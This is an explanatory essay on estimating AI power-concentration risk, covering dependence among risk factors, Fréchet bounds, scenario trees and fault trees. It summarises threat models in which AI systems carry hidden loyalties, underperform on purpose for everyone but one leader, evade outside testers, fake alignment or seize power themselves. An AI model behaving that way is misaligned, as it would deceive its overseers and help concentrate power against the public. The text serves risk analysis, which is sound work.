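# Modeling dependence among AI risk factors with scenario trees, Bayesian networks and copulas

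## What does it mean for the drivers of AI power concentration to be dependent?

AI power concentration occurs when a small group uses artificial intelligence (AI) to gain far more political, military or economic power than others can check. The group could be the leadership of an AI company, a head of state with a few officials, or a circle of military commanders. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes the most extreme case as a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions.

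AI power concentration of this kind has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from the historical record. Forecasters usually break it into several conditions that make it more likely, known as drivers or risk factors. They estimate the probability of each one and then combine the estimates, which requires an assumption about how strongly the risk factors are linked. Two risk factors are dependent when learning that one has happened changes the probability of the other. If the risk factors tend to occur together, the probability that all of them occur can be many times larger than the product of their separate probabilities.

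### Three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three such drivers. The paper considers AI that outperforms top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. AI was far less capable than this when the paper was written.

One driver is singular loyalty, in which AI systems obey one leader. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. Replacing them with loyal AI systems removes that check. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The robots follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which has priority when the two conflict.

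A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for somebody else, most likely an executive at a leading AI project. In 2025, it would have been hard to build this loyalty into a prominent system because the work would have involved too many people to stay hidden. That will probably change once AI systems do the development work. An executive could then order one generation of systems to make the next one loyal, and so on until the loyalty reaches systems that a military buys.

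The remaining driver is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. If everyone had the same AI, rival groups could keep one another in check. Davidson et al. expect access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs, accelerating progress and government centralisation could leave fewer leading projects. Inside each project, AI systems could replace the staff who now share access, leaving only senior leaders with access.

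The paper argues that exclusive access makes both kinds of loyalty more likely. A head of state with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and whether the systems already there would support a coup. A chief executive with the best research and hacking tools could insert secret loyalties that no outsider can detect. Openly loyal systems inside a company can also build secret loyalties into their successors. Secretly loyal systems can in turn create exclusive access by helping one person fully while underperforming for everyone else.

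A short vignette in the paper shows these drivers in sequence. In 2030 the US government centralises advanced AI development in a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will weaponise his technology, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing, because the project's capabilities exceed everyone else's. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that carry the hidden loyalty. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

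In this story, exclusive access made the secret loyalty easier to create and harder to find, because it provided both the plan and a way to get past the inspectors. The paper concludes that such interactions make a coup more likely than it would be if the risk factors were independent. However, its argument is qualitative. A vignette can show that a link is possible, but not how strong it is, which a forecaster needs to know.

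### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

The marginal probability of an event, written P(A), is its probability whatever happens to the other events. The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. The joint probability P(A and B) is the probability that both happen. The product rule connects them:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

The rule is exact for any two events, however they are related (P(A) only has to be above zero, so that the conditional probability has a meaning). It extends to three events:

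P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The last term is conditional on both earlier events, so a forecaster who uses P(C|A) instead implicitly assumes that, once A has occurred, B makes no further difference to the probability of C.

The probability that A and B both occur is always P(A) × P(B|A). A forecaster can multiply the marginals, P(A) × P(B), only if A and B are independent, meaning that P(B|A) = P(B), an assumption that the coup paper rejects.

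An invented example shows how much dependence can change a joint probability. Let A be exclusive access and B the deployment of loyal AI in the military, each with a marginal probability of 20%. If they are independent, both happen with a probability of 4%. If A would raise the chance of B to 50%, both happen with a probability of 20% × 50% = 10%. For B to keep its marginal probability of 20%, its chance without A must then fall to 12.5%, since 20% × 50% + 80% × 12.5% = 20%. A forecaster who gave B a 50% chance with A, a 20% chance without A and a 20% chance overall would have incoherent probabilities, meaning that together they break the rules of probability.

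Dependence in this sense has no direction. In the same example, P(A|B) is also 50%, because A and B happen together in 10% of cases and B happens in 20%. So we can't tell from a high conditional probability alone whether A causes B, B causes A, or neither.

Three events can be independent in every pair but not independent as a group. If each event has a probability of 20% and every pair occurs together exactly 4% of the time, the probability of all three occurring can be anywhere from 0 to 4%. Full independence also requires this probability to equal the product of the three individual probabilities, which is 0.8%.

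### Four sources of dependence

The simplest source of dependence is one risk factor helping to cause another. Exclusive access helps a leader obtain loyal AI, as in the Prometheus vignette, so P(loyal AI | exclusive access) is higher than P(loyal AI).

Two risk factors can also rise together although neither affects the other, because a common cause drives both. Rapid AI progress is the obvious candidate. Forethought expects that once AI can automate AI research, the first project to get there might quickly pull far ahead of its competitors, which would give it exclusive access to the most capable AI. The same progress would transform military technology and put armed forces under pressure to deploy autonomous systems before anyone has vetted them properly. It would also strain the institutions that are supposed to resist concentration of power. 80,000 Hours warns that elections could come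 too slowly to have much influence, and that people without the best AI might be unable to follow events. A forecaster who learns that one of these things has happened should suspect rapid progress and raise the probability of the others. Bayesian networks, which a later section covers, represent this pattern directly.

One outcome can prevent another. In April 2025, a forum post titled *AI-enabled coups* presented the coup paper, and some of the comments discussed AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. Starting from the suggestion that a human takeover might be a tenth as bad, one commenter reasoned that preventing coups might do more harm than good if a human takeover ended the race between developers and that race caused most of the risk of AI takeover. Another commenter calculated that if a human takeover loses 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover loses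 nearly all of it, a higher chance of human takeover is an improvement for anyone who gives AI takeover more than a 10% chance.

That threshold depends on the commenter's explicit assumption that human takeover displaces futures with an AI takeover and futures with no takeover in equal proportion. Finnveden agreed that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a coup, because the race inside the country would be over and AI systems that had seized a country and handed it back to the person giving the orders would look well aligned, meaning that they do what their operators intend. But he rejected the equal proportions. He argued that anyone who attempts a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power, which gives misaligned systems an easy opportunity to take over themselves. If they don't, AI takeover was probably unlikely in that world anyway, so a successful human coup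 mostly replaces futures in which nobody would have taken over.

This difference can reverse the policy advice even when the probability of AI takeover stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI takeover has a 30% chance if no human coup occurs, and that it loses all of a future's value while a human coup loses a tenth. Now suppose human coups replace 100 of the futures without one. If they replace AI takeovers and other outcomes in proportion to their probability, 30 of the 100 futures would otherwise have ended in AI takeover, so the loss falls from the value of 30 futures to that of 10. If Finnveden is right and the figure is, say, 5 out of 100, the loss rises from 5 to 10.

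A reply in the same thread disputed that the remaining risk would fall much, because the international race would go on and a misaligned AI might keep using human leaders until it no longer needed them. It also argued that a world where someone could take over the United States had probably neglected information security and alignment audits (checks on whether a system has hidden goals), which protect against AI takeover too. If weak safeguards are a common cause of both outcomes, news of a coup would be a reason to think AI takeover more likely, which works against foreclosure. Finnveden conceded that his argument about the race fails if the leading countries are very close. He also noted that people might disagree over how to classify a ruler who believes himself in charge while AI systems are certain to prevail. The participants did not settle whether the dependence is positive or negative,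 and it would be unwise to assume either.

Finally, people's response to one risk factor can reduce another. Adam Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that dramatic AI accidents might encourage careful regulation, which could reduce other harms from AI. Responses can also shift risk from one actor to another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of stricter government oversight of AI companies, which might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A forecaster who treated company and government power grabs as unrelated would miss this tradeoff.

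### When harms interact

Bales mentions the helpful effect of accidents only in a footnote, because his subject is polycrisis, which he uses to mean a set of harms that interact to do much more damage than they would separately. The harms he lists include AI-enabled cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of weapons, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. His main argument is that several of these would weaken society's general ability to deal with problems. Inequality and unemployment can cause unrest and weaken the state, repeated attacks can exhaust institutions, wealthy elites can insulate themselves and lose the motive to act, and disinformation can prevent agreement on what is wrong.

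In Bales's account, power concentration is one of the interacting harms. In its extreme form, it is also a route to lasting catastrophe, because a society that cannot coordinate will struggle to stop those with the best AI from accumulating more power. Bales claims only that such a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study. He chose to focus on scenarios that go badly, so his paper is poor evidence about how often harmful interactions would outweigh helpful ones.

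Bales's claim is also about how severe the harms are, not how likely they are to occur together. Suppose two harms each have a 20% chance of occurring and a severity of 1 unit (again, invented figures). If the severities add up, the expected total harm is 0.4 units whether or not the harms are dependent. Suppose instead that the two together have a severity of 5 units. The expected total is then 0.52 units if the harms are independent and both occur 4% of the time, but 0.70 if both occur 10% of the time. If Bales is right about severity, forecasts of total harm therefore need an estimate of dependence.

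### An illustrative example

A single example makes the formal tools in the following sections easier to compare. The one below has three events, and all its inputs are invented for illustration, unlike Davidson's own estimate of 10%, which the next section discusses.

| Event | Meaning | Marginal probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| X | A small group has exclusive access to the strongest AI | 20% |
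| L | AI loyal to that group runs much of the military and government | 20% |
| F | Courts, legislature, press and rival firms fail to stop a power grab | 20% |

X is exclusive access, as defined in the coup paper. L combines the paper's singular and secret loyalties, since whether the loyalty is open makes little difference here. F is an addition based on Davidson's point in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025) that the rest of society may refuse to go along when someone declares a coup.

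In this example, power is successfully concentrated only if all three events happen. This condition is stricter than in the coup paper, which argues that a group with exclusive access might secretly build its own military force without any loyal AI in the existing army, and that a serious risk remains even when several companies have similar AI. The example therefore covers only one route to AI power concentration. It also treats each event as either happening or not, although access and loyalty come in degrees.

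If X, L and F are independent, the probability of the outcome is 20% × 20% × 20% = 0.8%, or 1 in 125. Without that assumption, it is P(X) × P(L|X) × P(F|X and L), and the marginals give only the first term. The arguments above are reasons to put P(L|X) above 20%. P(F|X and L) is harder to judge. A group with the best AI and a loyal army would be difficult to stop, and rapid progress would leave courts and legislatures little time to respond, but a visible concentration of power could also alarm rival firms, the press and politicians early enough for them to act.

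## How far can the answer move if only the separate probabilities are known?

In his August 2025 AXRP interview, Tom Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, called the number "very made up", and said his rough figure for AI takeover was about the same. Reasoning aloud, he thought it fairly likely that a few companies will build superintelligent AI, that their chief executives will face few effective checks, and that they will want somewhat more influence than they have. He was less sure that an executive would do something as egregious as install a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work if one did. For a rough calculation, he supposed "two steps which are 40% each". He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the head of state, and perhaps the probabilities of the two routes should be added.

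Davidson made up his number on the spot, so nobody should hold him to it. But his reasoning uses the same two operations as nearly every such estimate: multiplying the probabilities of steps that must all happen, and adding the probabilities of routes that would each be enough. Both operations assume something about dependence. Without such an assumption, the separate probabilities give only a range for the answer.

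### Two steps that must both happen

The ends of that range are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, although George Boole had the idea in 1854. For two events they are:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper bound holds because A and B can't both happen more often than either one does. The lower bound comes from the probability that at least one happens, which is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), since adding P(A) and P(B) counts the overlap twice. This probability can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. If that is negative, the lower bound is zero.

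If two steps each have a 40% probability, the probability that both happen is between 0% and 40%. It is 16% if the steps are independent. It would be 0% if executives attempted a coup only when it would fail, and 40% if they attempted one exactly when it would succeed. The actual probability is probably above 16%, because an executive with a very capable AI adviser would have some idea beforehand whether the plan would work.

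The range of 0% to 40% assumes that both figures are marginal probabilities. If Davidson's second 40% was the chance that the plan works given that somebody tries it, the product rule applies and the answer is exactly 16%. He didn't specify, though his wording of the technical question (would this actually work out?) fits the conditional reading better. If the second figure is marginal, a forecaster who wants a single answer has to estimate the probability of the second step given that the first has happened.

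The lower bound is above zero only when the probabilities are high. If two steps each have a 70% probability, both must happen at least 40% of the time, because each fails 30% of the time and those failures can cover at most 60%.

### Two routes that would each be enough

The same reasoning extends to any number of events. For k events with probabilities p₁ to pₖ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ)

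max(p₁, …, pₖ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₖ)

The lower bound in the top line holds because all k events happen unless at least one fails to, and the chance of a failure is at most the sum of the separate chances of failure. The lower bound in the bottom line holds because at least one event happens whenever the most likely one does. The sum in that line is an upper bound because it counts every overlap more than once. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves both lines in a more general form, for events that are each conditional on something else. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, calls these ranges sharp, meaning that some pattern of dependence reaches each end, so nobody can narrow them without further information.

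Suppose the company route and the executive route each have a 10% chance of succeeding (an assumed figure, since Davidson gave none for the separate routes). The probability that at least one succeeds is then between 10% and 20%, and is 19% if they are independent. Adding the two chances to get 20% is correct only if the routes never both succeed.

Completed coups may be nearly mutually exclusive, since two groups cannot both end up in sole control of a country. But then each 10% has to be the chance that a coup actually happens by that route. If a forecaster estimates the company route as if no head of state were competing, and the executive route as if no company were, both figures include the worlds in which either route would have worked. Those worlds could be common, because both routes become easier when very few organisations have the best AI.

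Positive dependence between two events raises the chance that both happen and lowers the chance that at least one happens by the same number of percentage points. With more than two events, the chance that all of them happen is higher than the product of their separate probabilities if each event becomes more likely once all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that at least one happens is lower than it would be under independence if each event becomes less likely when none of the earlier ones has happened.

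Davidson's estimate involves alternative routes, each made up of steps, so ignoring dependence could make it too low or too high. Suppose there are two routes, each requiring two steps that each have a 40% chance of success (again an invented figure). If all the steps are independent, each route has a 16% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 29.4%. If success at the first step instead raises the chance of the second to 60%, each route has a 24% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 48% if the routes never succeed together, but 24% if they always do, which is lower than under full independence.

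### The bounds for X, L and F

In the example, exclusive access (X), loyal AI in the military and government (L) and the failure of outside checks (F) each have an invented probability of 20%. The table shows what follows from these three probabilities alone.

| Outcome (invented inputs) | Lowest possible | If independent | If the three always coincide | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three happen | 0% | 0.8% | 20% | 20% |
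| At least two happen | 0% | 10.4% | 20% | 30% |
| At least one happens | 20% | 48.8% | 20% | 60% |

The example counts power as concentrated only if all three events happen, so the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Assuming independence gives 0.8%, which is near the bottom of this range and 25 times smaller than the top. The gap widens quickly as a forecaster adds conditions. With five events of 20% each, the upper bound is still 20%, but the product under independence is 0.032%, 625 times smaller. Splitting a scenario into more steps and multiplying their marginal probabilities can therefore make almost any scenario look negligible.

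The middle row matters if two of the three risk factors would be enough. This is plausible because a group with loyal AI throughout the army might not need exclusive access as well. The 30% figure comes from Salako's formula for at least k out of n events. It requires each pair of risk factors to occur together 10% of the time, but all three never to occur together. Learning that any one has occurred then raises the chance of each of the others from 20% to 50%.

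### Knowing how often each pair coincides

That last case is a warning for forecasters who hope to settle the matter by estimating the dependence between each pair of risk factors. Suppose that they agree that each pair among X, L and F coincides with a probability of 7%. This is well above the 4% that independence would give, and it means that P(L|X) is 35%. Let t be the probability that all three happen. The other combinations are then fixed:

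- exactly two happen, for any given pair: 7% − t
- only X happens, and likewise only L or only F: 20% − 2 × (7% − t) − t = 6% + t
- none happens: 61% − t

These add up to 100% whatever t is. The only other requirement is that none of them is negative, which holds for every t from 0% to 7%. At 0%, outside checks always hold against a group that has both exclusive access and loyal AI, perhaps because the combination is so visible that everybody resists it. At 7%, outside checks always fail against such a group. The pairwise figures are consistent with every value in this range, including the 2.45% that results from using P(F|X) in place of P(F|X and L).

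The pairwise figures are a reasonable basis for estimating the chance that at least one risk factor happens, but a poor one for estimating the chance that all of them do. The chance of at least one is 60% − 21% + t, or 39% to 46%, compared with 20% to 60% without the pairwise figures. Pairwise information also gives a narrow range for this chance when every pair is exactly independent, a case that *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) examines in detail. The paper's formula gives at most 52% for at least one of X, L and F, close to the 48.8% under full independence.

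Forecasters often express the link between a pair as a correlation, here a number from −1 to 1 calculated by scoring each event 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the formula that Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, use, it is:

correlation = (P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)) / √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

Two events of 20% that coincide 7% of the time have a correlation of 0.03 / 0.16, or about 0.19. Even with this low correlation, if one event happens, the chance of the other rises from 20% to 35%. The Fréchet bounds also limit which correlations are possible. For two events of 20%, the correlation can't be below −0.25. For events of 20% and 5%, it can't be above about 0.46, even if the rarer event never happens without the other, so an expert's estimate of 0.8 for such a pair would be impossible.

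For two yes-or-no events, the marginals and the correlation determine the joint distribution. *Characterization of multi-way binary tables with uniform margins and fixed correlations* (Fontana, Perrone and Rapallo, 2026) shows that for three or more events, many joint distributions can fit the same marginals and pairwise correlations. The usual methods for building a joint distribution from pairwise correlations pick one of these, often without acknowledging that others exist. So when software uses pairwise correlations to produce a single probability for X, L and F, its method determines P(F|X and L), rather than anything the user specified.

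There may also be no joint distribution that fits the pairwise figures, even though each figure is possible by itself. Suppose X happens 20% of the time, and someone estimates that X and L occur together 18% of the time, X and F 18%, and L and F only 2%. All three must then occur together at least 16% of the time, which contradicts the 2% estimate for L and F.

With three events this is easy to spot by hand. With more events, Wong and Ben Chaouch treat the probability of each combination of events as an unknown. They then use linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to find values that match all the stated figures or prove that none exist. Ramachandra and Natarajan describe a similar program that finds the highest probability compatible with those figures. The difficulty is that the number of combinations grows quickly, from 8 for 3 events to 1,024 for 10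 and more than a million for 20.

### Safeguards that share a weakness

The rule for "all" also applies to safety measures, because a disaster that any one safeguard could stop happens only if every safeguard fails. Engineers call this use of multiple safeguards defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques for making AI safe, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

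Real techniques are somewhere in between, and Dung and Mai tried to find out where by checking seven of them against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheapest are training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI system, and letting a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. By their assessment, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including dangerous generalisation from training to new situations and AI systems that only pretend to be aligned. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. It rests on argument rather than measured failure rates, so it can identify shared weaknesses but cannot give a joint probability.

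It does support their advice to value a technique partly for how differently it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second safeguard also fails 10% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when the first has failed, there is an 8% chance that both fail. If the second safeguard is instead much less reliable, failing 30% of the time, but fails independently of the first, the chance that both fail is 3%.

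Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a similar problem in an argument about human survival by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They consider four things that could save humanity from extremely powerful AI: a technical barrier to building it, a ban, alignment, and oversight that catches and disables dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. Grossi objects that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on aligned AI, then oversight has only a 25% chance of success once alignment has failed. The chance that all four fail rises to 9.375%, a 50% increase (Grossi calls it "roughly a 33% increase"). If a third of oversight's chance of success depends on alignment and another third on a successful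 ban, the chance that all four fail is about 10.4%.

Cappelen and his colleagues could reply that their 50% was already conditional on the earlier failures, in which case Grossi has nothing to correct. Davidson's second 40% is ambiguous in the same way. But Grossi accepts their formula and objects that 50% is no longer a natural guess once one asks what oversight would consist of after alignment has failed. He gets his own numbers by giving equal probability to possibilities he has no reason to rank, a principle he admits is controversial, so they illustrate the direction of the effect better than its size.

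Outside checks on a power grab have this structure too. F happens only if courts, legislature, press and rival firms all fail, so its invented 20% already reflects a judgement about how correlated their failures are. Correlation also matters for a safeguard that Davidson proposes in the AXRP interview, where two companies train their AI systems separately, the systems audit each other for secret loyalties, and one can shut down a military robot that the other controls. He argues that a secret loyalty in one system would be little reason to suspect the other. That seems right for a plot inside one company, but it is less convincing for a head of state, who might be able to demand loyal systems from both companies at once.

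## What does a scenario tree represent, and what does it leave out?

A scenario tree is a branching diagram of how a series of events could turn out, in which each branch carries a probability conditional on the branches before it. The marginal and pairwise probabilities of exclusive access (X), loyal AI (L) and the failure of outside checks (F) give only a range for the chance that all three happen. To draw a tree, a forecaster has to supply the missing conditional probabilities, such as the chance that outside checks fail once a group has both exclusive access and loyal AI, and these reduce the range to a single value.

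### How to build a tree

The forecaster first puts the events in order, usually by when they would happen. The tree begins at a single point and splits into one branch for each possible outcome of the first event. Each branch then splits for the second event, and so on. The branches at a split have to cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 100%.

A path from the starting point to an end point, called a leaf, is one complete scenario. Its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path, by the product rule. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the leaves in which it occurs, because no two leaves can both come true.

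Engineers call a scenario tree an event tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a nuclear reactor that loses its coolant. The tree starts with that accident and branches on whether each safety system works and whether the operators respond correctly.

Every event must be defined on every branch. F, the failure of outside checks, is hard to define this way because in many futures nobody attempts a power grab. In the tree, F therefore means that these checks would fail if somebody attempted one.

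### The example in full

Suppose a forecaster takes the events in the order X, L, F and gives these probabilities, all invented for illustration:

- Exclusive access (X) has a probability of 20%.
- Loyal AI in the military and government (L) has a probability of 60% with exclusive access and 10% without it.
- Outside checks fail (F) with a probability of 60% if both X and L have happened, 35% if exactly one has, and 10% if neither has.

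The tree has eight leaves:

| X | L | F | Calculation (invented inputs) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 20% × 60% × 60% | 7.2% |
| yes | yes | no | 20% × 60% × 40% | 4.8% |
| yes | no | yes | 20% × 40% × 35% | 2.8% |
| yes | no | no | 20% × 40% × 65% | 5.2% |
| no | yes | yes | 80% × 10% × 35% | 2.8% |
| no | yes | no | 80% × 10% × 65% | 5.2% |
| no | no | yes | 80% × 90% × 10% | 7.2% |
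| no | no | no | 80% × 90% × 90% | 64.8% |

The probability that all three risk factors occur together is 7.2%, nine times the 0.8% it would be if they were independent. Exclusive access raises the chance of loyal AI from 20% to 60%, and the two together raise the chance that outside checks fail from 20% to 60%.

The whole increase comes from dependence, because no risk factor has become more likely overall. L occurs with X in 12% of all cases and without X in 8%, for a total of 20%. The probabilities of the four leaves with F also add up to 20% (7.2% + 2.8% + 2.8% + 7.2%).

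The same leaves give the probabilities of other outcomes. At least two of the three risk factors occur in 17.6% of cases, compared with 10.4% if they were independent. At least one occurs in 35.2% of cases, compared with 48.8%, because the factors tend to occur together.

The order in which the forecaster considers the events doesn't affect the result. If the forecaster starts with F, which has a probability of 20%, the table implies probabilities of 50% for X given F and 72% for L given both, and the product is again 7.2%. But few people could say directly how likely exclusive access is in a world where the courts and rival firms would fail to stop a coup. Chronological order usually gives easier questions, because each one is about what happens next in a situation the forecaster can picture.

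The 60% probability of F after both X and L is probably the hardest input to defend, since people might resist such a visible concentration of power. If it were 20%, the probability of all three would be 2.4%, still three times the result under independence. The marginal probability of F would then fall to 15.2%. A forecaster who was confident in the original marginal of 20% would have to raise another branch, for example by increasing the probability of F when neither X nor L occurs from 10% to about 16.7%. Comparing a tree's implied marginals with direct estimates is a useful way to check whether the inputs are coherent.

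### The same tree without dependence

If the forecaster draws the same diagram but writes 20% for L on both branches and 20% for F on all four, the probability of the leaf with all three events falls back to 0.8%. The tree still has eight leaves and looks just as detailed, but it now assumes full independence. To represent dependence, the forecaster has to give the same event different probabilities on different branches.

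This mistake is easy to make when different people estimate different events. A constitutional lawyer asked how likely the courts and legislature are to fail might say 20%, averaging over all the futures that seem possible. But the tree needs the lawyer's estimate for futures in which one group already has the best AI and a loyal army. If nobody describes that situation, the lawyer will give a marginal probability, and whoever draws the tree may copy it onto every branch.

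Even a tree with the right conditional probabilities doesn't show why the events are linked. The probability of L could be 60% with exclusive access and 10% without it because exclusive access helps a group obtain loyal AI, or because rapid AI progress makes both more likely. The same tree fits both explanations, but they have different implications for policy. Suppose a government prevents exclusive access by making the leading company share its systems. If exclusive access is the whole reason for the difference, the probability of loyal AI falls from 20% to 10%. If rapid progress is the whole reason, and the policy doesn't slow it, the probability stays at 20%.

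### Branches that exclude each other

Any two branches at a split exclude each other, so they can't be independent if both have a probability above zero. For two such branches A and B, P(A and B) is zero, but independence would require it to equal P(A) × P(B), which is above zero.

For example, suppose a tree has one branch in which a company is the first to seize control of a country and another in which the head of state is, each with an invented probability of 10%. If we learn that the company was first, the probability that the head of state was first falls from 10% to zero. This is the strongest negative dependence possible. If the two events were independent, both would happen in 1% of cases, which is impossible because only one of them can be first.

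People who call branches independent may mean, correctly, that they can estimate what follows each one separately. For example, giving L a 60% chance after X does not restrict its chance without X. But raising the probability of one branch means lowering that of at least one other.

The confusion can also lead to double counting if branches meant to exclude each other overlap. For example, one branch might cover people using AI to seize power, and another might cover AI systems seizing it for themselves. A future in which a ruler takes power with the help of AI systems that later replace him belongs on both. The tree then needs a separate branch for futures with both kinds of seizure, or branches defined by which kind happens first.

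### Fault trees work back from the harm

A fault tree starts with the harm, called the top event, and works back to its possible causes. Logic gates connect its layers. An AND gate means that the event above happens only if all the events below it do, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For X, L and F, the fault tree is a single AND gate with power concentration above it and the three risk factors below.

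Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) is an early example for AI. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The paper focuses on AI that repeatedly improves itself, starting from a first system called a seed AI.

The catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together. Three give the AI enough of an advantage to take over the world: such self-improvement is possible, somebody builds a seed AI, and attempts to contain it fail. The other three make its actions unsafe: human attempts to give it safe goals fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them. Further down the tree, OR gates represent alternative routes. For instance, a seed AI could have a new design or be an emulation of a whole human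 brain. Emulation has its own AND gate because somebody must scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital representation and simulate it.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they considered many of the values highly uncertain and thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. Anyone who adds probabilities has to decide how to combine them at an AND gate. If the six conditions each have a marginal probability of 50% (an invented figure), multiplying gives about 1.6%, but the true probability that all six hold could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. A basic fault tree makes it easy to enter marginal probabilities and multiply them, because it has one place for each condition, whereas an event tree has a separate place for each conditional probability.

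There are reasons to expect dependence in this model. Barrett and Baum note that an earlier seed AI might improve more slowly and be easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that early and late creation are equally likely. If creation is early, containment fails 40% of the time and attempts at safe goals fail 80% of the time; if it is late, these figures are reversed. Each kind of failure then has a marginal probability of 60%, and multiplying the two gives a 36% chance of both. But if the failures are independent once the timing is known, both happen in only 32% of cases, so ignoring dependence overstates the risk in this example.

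Barrett and Baum also add possible interventions to the fault tree, with arrows to the conditions they affect. One is a board that reviews risky research, which could stop a project from building a seed AI or require containment if the project goes ahead. Without an effective board, a seed AI is more likely to be built and more likely to be uncontained, so these two conditions should tend to occur together.

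The gates can be uncertain too. Developers could try to make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself, or while it is doing so. Barrett and Baum did not know whether one of these would be enough or both would be necessary, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. Suppose each kind of attempt has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the other. If one success is enough, the overall effort has a 25% chance of failing, because both attempts must fail. If both have to succeed, the chance is 75%. But if the two attempts always fail together, the chance is 50% with either gate.

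Even a single gate can be worded inconsistently. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping containment. The two versions can give very different probabilities. The second is more plausible, since either safeguard would be enough if it worked.

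Fault trees also help analysts find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. If any two of X, L and F would be enough for power concentration, the minimal cut sets are X with L, X with F, and L with F. When the probabilities are small, analysts often add up the probabilities of the cut sets to estimate the probability of the harm. In the example, these are 12%, 10% and 10%, which add up to 32%, but the eight leaves give 17.6%. The sum is too high because it counts the cases with all three events three times. Under independence, the same shortcut gives 12%, much closer to the correct 10.4%.

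### Scenarios without probabilities

Many studies of the future of AI describe scenarios without saying how likely each one is. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, present five scenarios, each with two endings. They arrange them by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is, though they caution that neither dimension is precisely defined and that the placement is approximate.

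A reader might take such a set as evidence of whether fast progress and centralisation go together. The table below pairs each scenario's storyline in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* with the initial growth the centre assumed in computing power for the largest training runs.

| Scenario | Assumed yearly growth in training compute | Who develops the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
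| Plateau | 2.5 times | Many developers, with widely available open models |
| Big AI | 3 times | A handful of American companies |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | Companies working under international agreements |
| Arms race | 3.25 times | State-backed projects in the United States and China |
| Take-off | 3.5 times | A leading company in each of the two countries, with some open releases |

The slowest scenario is also the most decentralised, but centralisation doesn't keep rising with speed. A few companies dominate in Big AI, where progress is moderate. In Take-off, where progress is fastest, two companies pull ahead of their domestic rivals, but they also release powerful models openly, and more competitors later catch up. Several combinations of speed and centralisation were evidently considered plausible, but the scenarios don't show how probable centralisation is if progress is fast.

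The same set of scenarios can be compatible with both independence and dependence between factors. Suppose, for illustration, that fast progress and centralisation each have a probability of 50%, and a study contains one scenario for each of the four combinations. If the two factors are independent, each combination has a probability of 25%. If centralisation instead has an 80% chance when progress is fast and a 20% chance when it is slow, then fast progress with centralisation and slow progress without it each have a probability of 40%, and the other two combinations have 10% each.

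The way the Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios makes it even harder to infer dependence from them. The researchers began with nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI agents can greatly accelerate AI research and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. They tried to choose factors as causally independent as possible. They then generated all 512 combinations, discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten main narratives.

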